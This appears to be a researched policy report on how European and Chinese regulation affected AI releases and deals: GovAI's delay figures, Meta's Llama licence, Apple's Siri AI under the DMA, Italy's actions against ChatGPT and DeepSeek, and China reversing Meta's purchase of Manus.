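The 11% combines short delays with models that never arrived, so it is a poor guide to how much Europeans missed. Access to the best model is a better measure. The researchers identified the leading model at each point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by general ability. Britain never had to wait for the leading model. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked first but Europeans could not use it in the company's web app. European developers could build on it through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans.

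Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases of the four companies, probably in part because it gives its Llama models away and earns its money from advertising, so it loses little revenue when it holds a model back. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and lose sales every day they wait. This explanation would also fit the general decline in delays over the eight years, which the researchers suggest may have come from AI laboratories turning into commercial companies with experienced legal departments. Delays may also have declined because regulators had by then explained how data protection law applies to language models.

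The researchers found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. Developers restricted a few models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. The researchers think American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### Data protection law and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people. Like the AI Act, it can bind companies with no office in Europe. The GDPR does so if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is more.

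Language models are hard to reconcile with the GDPR. Developers train them on huge collections of web pages, which contain names, opinions and medical histories. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data and gives people rights to correct or erase it, which are hard to honour once a model has been trained on it. GovAI's researchers found that training on personal data was the main difficulty, and that images, audio and live video seemed to face greater barriers than text. A photograph or recording can identify someone even without a name attached.

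Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, which makes the comparison useful. The researchers attribute the EU's higher rate of delay to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain what the law required. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, but the European Data Protection Board, through which the national regulators agree common positions, did not issue an opinion on AI models until December 2024. Until then, a developer could not be sure that what satisfied one national regulator in the EU would satisfy the others, while in Britain it had to deal with only one regulator.

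Other differences between the EU and Britain could explain some of the gap. The EU has a competition law for large technology platforms that does not apply in Britain, and a company may launch in Britain first because its product only works in English. The gap between 11% and 7% also amounts to only about 15 releases. But if the researchers are right, a government could reduce delays by clarifying its rules sooner, without weakening them.

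Britain's experience in 2026 gives this some support. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that the country's Information Commission announced in October that the largest model developers had made commitments to improve data protection. The Commission also published its expectations of developers, which broadly match the EU's guidance but differ in practical details, such as which documents a developer must keep. British regulators therefore won concessions in a year when no public release had come late, at least until May.

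The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight years of data, and enforcement began after the data end. Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. A company may also hold back a product before a law applies, to see what the law will mean in practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the AI Act as the law cited in connection with an OpenAI delay before any of the Act's duties on models were in force.

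In the news article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute attributes the full 11% to data protection rules, although that figure includes delays for every reason. If regulation caused 82% of the cases in the EU, as it did overall, it delayed or stopped about 9% of releases there. Data protection law accounts for most but perhaps not all of that 9%. Markeviciute also reports that the European Parliament was considering changes to make the data rules more workable for AI developers, while a review of EU copyright law could make access to new models harder.

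### Meta and multimodal Llama

In July 2024 Meta decided not to release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU, though Europeans could still get a text-only Llama. Multimodal models can handle images, audio or video as well as text. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation but still planned to release the models in Britain, despite the similar law there. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* adds that data protection disputes had also led Meta to stop its AI assistant from launching in the EU and to suspend generative AI features in Brazil.

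A month earlier, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta for the whole EU had asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Britain's regulator had made a similar request. Meta resumed its plans after about three months in Britain, but only after almost a year in the EU. That fits GovAI's explanation that the regulator's speed mattered more than the law's wording.

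Because Llama's weights are public, Meta had to withhold the model through its licence. Under the licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there could not use the multimodal versions directly. They could still use products that others had built on them. A start-up in London could therefore build a product on multimodal Llama and sell it in Paris, but a Paris start-up could not build one.

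The licence depended on where a company was based, while the GDPR depends largely on whose data a company uses and whom it serves. A Parisian founder who moved to London could get the model, but would still be subject to the GDPR if the company kept serving French customers. Meta's licence therefore gave European start-ups a reason to move that the law had not. It also protected Europeans very little, since they could still use foreign products built on the same model. Meta repeated the approach in April 2025 with Llama 4, which it released everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

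### Apple and Siri AI

Apple's dispute with the EU is about competition law. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. On June 8, 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and announced that the next iPhone and iPad software in the EU would not include it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that Europeans will still get it on Mac computers and the Vision headset. The European Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the Mac and the Vision headset, so Apple withheld Siri AI almost exactly where the rule applied. The Apple Watch also loses Siri AI, because it needs a paired iPhone that has it.

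Siri AI can read a user's data and act in other apps. Apple argued that, under the Commission's reading of the DMA, it would have to let any company's assistant do the same, including sending messages and making purchases, without adequate protection. Security researchers have shown that the danger is real by hijacking AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed an intermediary program that would give rival assistants safe access to the same functions. It wanted to introduce the program over 18 months, while Siri AI was already on sale.

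The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching new products and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". According to Newsday (2026), Regnier described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Both descriptions of the plan are fair, because Apple offered to comply eventually, but its own assistant would have had a head start of up to 18 months in a market where habits form early.

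Apple's record makes its promise of later access harder to trust. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* cites a Free Software Foundation Europe finding that Apple had developed no new solution in response to any of 56 formal requests for access under the DMA. Apple also withheld its first AI features from European iPhones in October 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, and released them in April 2025 after months of negotiation.

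The tone between Apple and the EU has since improved. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reports that Apple's chief executive met the EU's technology commissioner around the end of June. In October Apple announced a home device, HomeView, that it would not sell in the EU, but it now said in the small print that it was working "constructively" with the EU (Schwuchow 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). European iPhones still did not have Siri AI on November 2.

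On that date *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), from the German technology site mobiFlip, argued that the EU had been a convenient excuse for Apple. Siri AI was still a test version even in English and lacked many languages, and Apple could have launched a reduced version in Europe, as Google does with Gemini. The site guesses that the finished product will reach Europe in spring 2027, at the same time as everywhere else. If so, Europeans will have missed only the test period and some hardware.

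Withholding one feature costs a company much less than leaving a market. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe, and few owners will switch brands because of a missing assistant. A threat to withhold Siri AI is therefore more believable than OpenAI's 2023 remark about leaving the EU, and less is at stake for both sides.

### What Europeans lose and gain by waiting

GovAI counted only language models, but many Europeans use AI as a feature of a phone, search engine or messaging app. Some well-known delays to these features were longer than the delay to Claude 3 Opus.

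| Product | Wait in the EU after the American launch |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 71 days |
| Google's chatbot Bard | Nearly four months |
| Apple's first AI features on the iPhone | About six months |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | Nine months, and only eight countries by April 2025 |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months |

These cases made the news because the waits were long, so their average would be a poor measure of the typical wait. The list could also include OpenAI's video generator Sora, which was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A fuller count of products would probably show a delay rate above 11%, since a feature built into a phone or a messaging service can fall under competition law as well as data protection law.

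Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is delaying a launch out of caution or for political effect, and both motives may apply to the same launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank that focuses on Europe, reports that the companies call their delays prudent, while many European policymakers believe the companies are trying to make a political point. A company with real legal doubts about a product also benefits in Brussels from publicizing them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, publicly attacked Apple's 2024 decision to hold back its AI features.

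It is just as hard to establish whether the delays made anyone safer, because a delay protects people only if the company uses it to improve the product or the regulator learns something. This seems to have happened with Bard, which Google launched in Britain and the United States in March 2023. Google postponed the EU launch until July after the Irish regulator asked for more information. The regulator said that Google had meanwhile made the service more transparent and changed the controls it gave users. Those are gains in privacy, and nobody appears to have measured them. Apple, by contrast, says that its delay itself protects people from a danger the law would create.

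A Meta vice president quoted by Taylor Wessing says European regulation can sometimes slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools". Civil society groups say safety should come before a quick launch, TechRepublic reports. GovAI's figures are consistent with both positions, because they measure how often people waited and don't show whether the wait was good or bad.

The effect on European start-ups depends on which version of a product arrives late. Claude 3 Opus reached European software developers on time, so start-ups building on it lost nothing. Meta's licence excluded European start-ups but let foreign competitors into their home market. Apple's decision prevents developers in the EU from testing Siri AI features in their iPhone apps, including apps they mean to sell to Americans. But a European company that makes a rival to Siri AI may gain customers while Siri AI is absent, and more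 if Apple eventually has to open the iPhone to the company's assistant.

John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, concludes in Markeviciute's report that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply rules. For a safety rule, that means comparing the delay with the harm the rule prevents. A ten-week wait for a chatbot is worthwhile if the checks made in that time prevent a serious accident, but not if the company spends it waiting for a letter.

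### Apps, venture capital and websites after the GDPR

Counting late releases misses products that a rule kept companies from building. Economists have looked for such losses under the GDPR, but their results concern privacy rules for businesses of every size, so they are at best indirect evidence about safety rules for a few AI developers.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 paper by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's model of the market, the GDPR reduces both the use of apps and the benefit consumers get from them by about a third in the long run, not counting any value people place on better privacy.

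App developers everywhere sell to Europeans, so the economists had no large group of unaffected apps to compare with. They had to rely heavily on the timing, and other changes in the app store during those years could account for part of the fall. The value of the missing apps is also disputed. Many apps have hardly any users, and some of those that disappeared may already have been abandoned. The economists reply that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new apps become popular. If the GDPR deters 500 developers at random, consumers lose about five popular apps, but if it deters only developers whose apps would have failed anyway, consumers lose none. The large estimate of consumer harm depends on the first case being closer to the truth.

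*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, first published as a working paper in 2018, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to the United States.

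Unlike the app study, this comparison has a control group, but it covers only about four months under the new law. Investors may have postponed deals until they understood the rules, so some of the money may have come later. The American market may also have been an imperfect control, because investors can move money between Europe and America. If an investor takes $10 million out of a Berlin start-up and puts it into one in Boston, the gap between the two markets widens by $20 million, although Europe has lost only $10 million. Such a shift is still a loss for a government worried about losing firms, but it may not reduce innovation worldwide.

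*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, recorded which technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall, though not in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have returned to their old suppliers because the suppliers had learned to comply, or because few regulators had punished anyone. Either way, the harm to competition would be temporary, but in the second case much of the law's benefit would be temporary too.

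The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, and the app and website results are consistent with fixed compliance costs weighing more on small companies. SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk cover far fewer companies, so the loss of half of all new apps is a poor guide to the effects of such laws. It is a more relevant warning about the AI Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems, which will apply to small companies that make hiring or medical software.

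## Italy against ChatGPT and DeepSeek: a local office or none

The GDPR applies to any foreign developer that serves Europeans, but a regulator can do much more about one with an office in Europe. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. In January 2025 it gave a similar order to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI changed its product and was back in Italy within a month, while DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. Both are privacy cases, but a safety regulator would have the same difficulty reaching a company abroad.

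### The suspension of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, told people enough about the training, or checked users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

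The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on April 11, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). By then OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the company would not have made such changes voluntarily. The Garante had no OpenAI office to inspect and no European assets to seize, but OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing users elsewhere, since authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states were opening investigations.

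### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared users in Italy with users in other European countries, where ChatGPT still worked. Their main measure was how often users published a release, a packaged version of a program, because publishing one requires writing and debugging code.

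Before the ban, Italian programmers and the comparison group published releases at very similar rates on working days. In the first two working days after it, Italian output fell by about half relative to the comparison group, then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

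ChatGPT was only four months old, so Italian programmers can hardly have depended on it for half their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that people lost time getting round the ban. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users and reports more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been distracting them, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so people may have evaded the ban mainly at home.

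*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub users, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Such an estimate understates the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some of the Italians it counts as cut off still had access. If a fifth of them kept using it through a VPN and lost nothing, the others' productivity fell by 10.9%. The studies' estimates are too far apart to show how much Italy lost from four weeks without ChatGPT. The evidence that users quickly looked for ways round the ban is much more consistent.

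### How the one-stop shop works

Euroconsumers (2025), a consumer group that filed a complaint against DeepSeek, points out that the GDPR's one-stop shop gives a company a single main regulator only if the company has an establishment in the EU.

Suppose an American company offers a chatbot in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If it has no office in any of them, each national authority can investigate it, restrict what it does with local people's data and fine it. If the company opens an office in Dublin that qualifies as its main or only establishment, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) becomes the lead authority. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the DPC rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute.

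The other authorities can therefore overrule a lenient draft. In 2021 they objected to the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the Board made the DPC raise the fine significantly, to €225 million. A lead authority that takes years to write a draft is harder for them to deal with. They can act without it only if a case concerns their own country alone, if they need urgent temporary measures, or if the lead authority declines the case.

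An establishment must carry out real activity, so registering a company is not enough. The AI Act's authorised representative, by contrast, is little more than a contact for regulators. *L'Europa val bene una birra* (Zallone, 2026) cites a 2024 opinion of the Board under which a company's EU headquarters is its main establishment only if the company decides there why and how it uses personal data. If managers in California make those decisions, the one-stop shop does not apply.

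### OpenAI's Irish company and the annulled fine

OpenAI registered its Irish company on March 24, 2023, four days after the ChatGPT bug and six days before the Italian ban. OpenAI later changed its terms to make the Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had begun formal proceedings against OpenAI 20 days earlier.

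The Garante then sent Ireland the possible breaches that were still continuing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data leak, establish a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages or run an earlier campaign ordered in April 2023. The Garante's *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) says the amount took account of OpenAI's cooperation.

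A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company opens its first EU establishment. Only a final decision fixes which authority is competent, and the Garante had not made one by February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction between finished and continuing breaches, because applying it would require a court to examine the breaches in order to decide which authority had the power to examine them. The judge also noted that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

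The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment came from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still take the case to Italy's supreme court.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the DPC to take over the case. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), arguing that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there and so may not extend to conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The data leak is the clearest example. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a leak, so OpenAI's time ran out around March 23, 2023, a day before it registered the Irish company. On this view, neither Italy nor Ireland can now punish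 the failure to report the leak in time.

### Ordinary compliance or choice of regulator

OpenAI had ordinary reasons to set up in Ireland. A company with many European users needs someone in Europe to answer their requests, and the law offers companies established there a single regulator. OpenAI registered the Irish company before the Italian ban, so it cannot have done so in response.

The less charitable reading is that OpenAI moved to Ireland because it wanted the DPC as its regulator. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* says the move was meant to ensure that the DPC would monitor OpenAI's compliance, as it does for Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* mentions the DPC's reputation for leniency and Ireland's favourable taxes. ADVANT Nctm now advises AI companies that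 their choice of country is "a strategic lever for risk management". The Rome court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) says the timing may have been a coincidence.

A company can benefit from having a single regulator even if that regulator is strict. Suppose twelve national authorities each have a 20% chance of fining a company €15 million. The expected cost is €36 million. If one lead authority replaces them and has a 40% chance of imposing a €50 million fine, the expected cost falls to €20 million, and the company needs one set of lawyers instead of twelve. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to open an EU office even if every regulator were equally tough, although this does not explain why it chose Dublin.

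### How strict Ireland has been

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) imposes some of Europe's largest fines. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* puts the 2025 total at just over €530.77 million, nearly half of all GDPR fines that year. One decision against TikTok accounted for €530 million. The DPC finished only four large inquiries in 2025, so a company's chance of a large fine in any one year is small.

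Companies also rarely pay their fines quickly. The privacy group noyb said in September 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies. The figure is low partly because billions of euros were under appeal in slow courts, but companies can still keep the money for years. Noyb made the claim while objecting to the appointment of a new commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta.

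The DPC has been quicker to intervene over AI, mostly without fines. It got Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts for almost a year. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It announced another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok, in *Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X (XIUC)*.

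This record does not show that Ireland is generally lenient towards AI developers. Ireland negotiates more than it punishes, but by March 2026 no country except Italy had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and Italy's was annulled. For a safety regulator, being able to stop a company's plans within weeks may be more useful than imposing a large fine years later. The DPC was able to take X to court in Dublin because X's European company is there.

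### DeepSeek's answer

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, found that DeepSeek had no offices or establishments outside China. DeepSeek's app became available worldwide on January 15, 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek for information on January 28, and the company removed the app from Italian app stores the next day.

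DeepSeek's two companies replied on January 30 that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". The same day, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

The companies' legal argument was weak but had some basis in the GDPR's recitals, under which a company does not target Europeans merely because they can open its website. But DeepSeek had offered its app in Italian stores, which is better evidence that it wanted Italian users. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the web version still worked after the app was removed and that Italians were using it, which in the Garante's view made the GDPR apply.

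Enforcing the order is harder. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) warns of criminal penalties and fines for disobedience, but DeepSeek's managers and offices are in China. Italy can still restrict access to the service through companies within its reach, such as app stores and internet providers, but that would not make DeepSeek answer questions or change how it handles data.

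### What the block achieved

People who had installed the DeepSeek app before Italy banned it could keep using it, according to La Via Italia, and DeepSeek later agreed to new terms for its Italian users. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstates the effect of the ban, which was still in force in March 2026, when it describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market."

That agreement was with AGCM, which also enforces consumer law and had opened its own case in April 2025. It accused DeepSeek of not warning users clearly that the chatbot makes things up. This time DeepSeek cooperated, filing its proposals through a law firm in Milan. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek promised to show Italian terms and a permanent warning in Italian to visitors with an Italian internet address, and to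 invest in reducing false answers. AGCM accepted the proposals in December 2025 and closed the case without a fine.

Neither regulator could easily collect a fine from DeepSeek, so the most likely reason it treated them differently is cost. A banner and a translation cost almost nothing, so even a small chance of trouble made them worthwhile. Satisfying the Garante could have meant changing how DeepSeek collects and stores data. Reducing false answers, as DeepSeek promised AGCM, sounds more expensive, but AGCM asked only for a report that it had taken the measures, not for proof of fewer errors. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI likewise called the changes to the interface and terms relatively easy and the technical improvements harder to guarantee in The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

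The block also left DeepSeek's models available, because the company publishes their weights. Anyone in Italy with a powerful enough computer can download and run a model, and others can use a copy hosted by another company. This is mostly good for privacy, because the user's questions no longer go to DeepSeek in China. If a company in Milan runs the model, that company is responsible for the data and the Garante can inspect the company.

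A safety regulator would be in a worse position. If the danger were that a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, removing the app would achieve very little, since people could still download the model, which has much the same abilities. The regulator could impose duties on Italian companies that host or sell access to the model, but it could not realistically supervise everyone who runs a copy at home.

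The Rome judgment may give DeepSeek a reason to open a European office. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately. Christakis and Monga note that if DeepSeek set up an establishment and a lead authority recognised it a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid. Europe would gain a company it could take to court, but might lose the power to punish what the company did before it had an office there. A safety rule with this effect would work badly if the most serious harm came soon after a model's launch, when a new developer is least likely to have an office.

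## Manus and rented chips: Chinese developers working abroad

Italy had trouble reaching a Chinese developer that had never opened an office in Europe, and China had trouble with Manus, a developer that had left the country. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), closed its Chinese offices in 2025, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, and by September Manus was independent again.

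Other Chinese developers stayed at home and moved only their computing. US law kept them from importing American chips, so they rented them in foreign data centres, and in November 2026 the US government restricted renting too. Both governments acted more to protect national security and their own industries than to make AI safe. But they based their controls on the origin of technology and the supply of computing power, which few safety rules have done so far.

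### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in April 2022. Its founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with almost the same name appeared around 2023, well before Manus had a product, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's study for the legal publisher Chambers.

Manus launched its agent in March 2025, and people were soon reselling invitation codes for tens of thousands of yuan (宋, 2026, *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu). Manus had no model of its own and ran the agent on Western language models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). 宋 thinks the company's main assets were a well-assembled product and a head start with users, and that rivals could copy the technology fairly easily.

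In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict investment in some Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury was reportedly examining the deal, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*.

Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. Chambers relays reports that most of its employees in China moved too, but 宋 writes that the company dismissed most of its Chinese workforce of about 120. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and subscriptions worth more than $100 million a year.

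Crellin reports that moving to Singapore let Manus get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Gordon adds that the move may also have made it easier to buy advanced Nvidia chips. The practice is common enough among Chinese companies to have a name, "Singapore-washing". TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein both tried it but still faced scrutiny in Washington.

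### The sale to Meta and the order to undo it

Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. Neither company disclosed the price. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was more than $2 billion, and other estimates reached $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese investors would keep a stake after the sale and that Manus would close its business in China.

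On January 8, China's commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the ministry would assess whether the purchase complied with the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, translated the statement and suggested that China might not punish Manus in the end, because the company seemed to have cut all its ties with the country.

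By March the authorities had called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* states that officials then barred both men from leaving the country, and the Financial Times reported the same. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as advice not to leave rather than a formal ban. The commerce ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

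The one-line order came on April 27 from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta, which replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

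By then, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had received their money.

### Why a Singapore address did not end China's authority

The only law Chinese officials are known to have applied covers security reviews of foreign investment. It requires foreign investors to notify the government before taking control of a business in certain sensitive sectors, including key technologies and important internet products. An investor with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and the last can be extended. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the authorities can also review and reverse a deal that nobody reported to them.

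This law does not obviously cover an American company buying a Singaporean one, but the study for Chambers suggests an explanation. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the order refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. The reviewers therefore seem to have treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as stages of a single project. On this reading, the sale prompted the review, but China's authority came from the work done in China.

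This link differs from the one in better-known disputes, where governments had power over foreign companies because the companies had customers in their territory. In 2001 the European Commission stopped two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, from merging because both had large sales in Europe. The United States could force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app's American business because TikTok had about 170 million American users. China could not threaten Manus with the loss of Chinese customers, because Manus was leaving the Chinese market altogether.

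| Question | What officials or the companies stated | What others report or infer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the order | The security review of foreign investment | Chambers infers that the sale counted as indirect investment in a Chinese project |
| Reasons for the order | None | Zhou infers concern about technology, data, evasion and American gains |
| Technology export rules | The commerce ministry would assess compliance; it published no finding | The Financial Times reported that officials were asking whether the move to Singapore had needed a licence |
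| Founders' travel | The commerce ministry was not aware of any restriction | Press reports range from advice to a ban |
| Ownership since August | Manus is separating from Meta | Caixin reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back |

The fullest guess at the reasons comes from *The Meta-Manus deal* by Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer. Zhou thinks the authorities saw core technology and skilled staff passing to an American rival, worried about data connected with China, and regarded the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. In Zhou's view, the regulators put substance over form, and the move changed little because the founders, the engineering and the early data were all Chinese.

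The technology export argument is the weakest part of the public case. China already required export licences for a catalogue of technologies, but the relevant entry covers AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages. Chambers concludes that nobody can tell from public information whether Manus's technology fits that entry. An agent built on Western models for customers abroad is not an obvious match. This may be why the order relied on the investment law, which only required officials to find a risk to national security.

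### How China enforced the order

Tech Brew doubted in April that China could block the purchase of a company that was no longer based there. China had no power over the Singapore company's registration, and Meta's headquarters are in California. But the two people who ran Manus were apparently in China and unable to leave, and several of its former shareholders were Chinese companies that could hardly refuse a request from Beijing to help reverse the deal. In August, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban now that the companies had cancelled the sale. The timing suggests officials had used the ban as leverage, although they never acknowledged it.

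Manus could not challenge the order in court either, because China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final and rules out both administrative appeals and lawsuits. While a review is under way, the parties can consult the reviewers, change the deal or accept conditions. Chambers presumes that such talks took place and failed, but neither side has described any.

Manus's *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced on August 11 that the company would soon be independent again. To satisfy regulators in certain countries, Manus would delete the data that some users had generated since Meta bought the company on December 29. Those users had until August 23 to back up their data and could restore it two days later. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back. The Financial Times put the valuation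 under discussion at $2 billion and expected Tencent to become the largest shareholder, according to eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that the founding team was running Manus again by early September.

The order brought a company that had left China back under partly Chinese ownership, but it did not make the product safer, and the product served much the same users throughout. The order also delayed Manus. 宋 writes that in the eight months between the sale and the separation, the big model developers built agents into their own products and free alternatives improved, so Manus lost much of its head start.

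### What founders may learn from it

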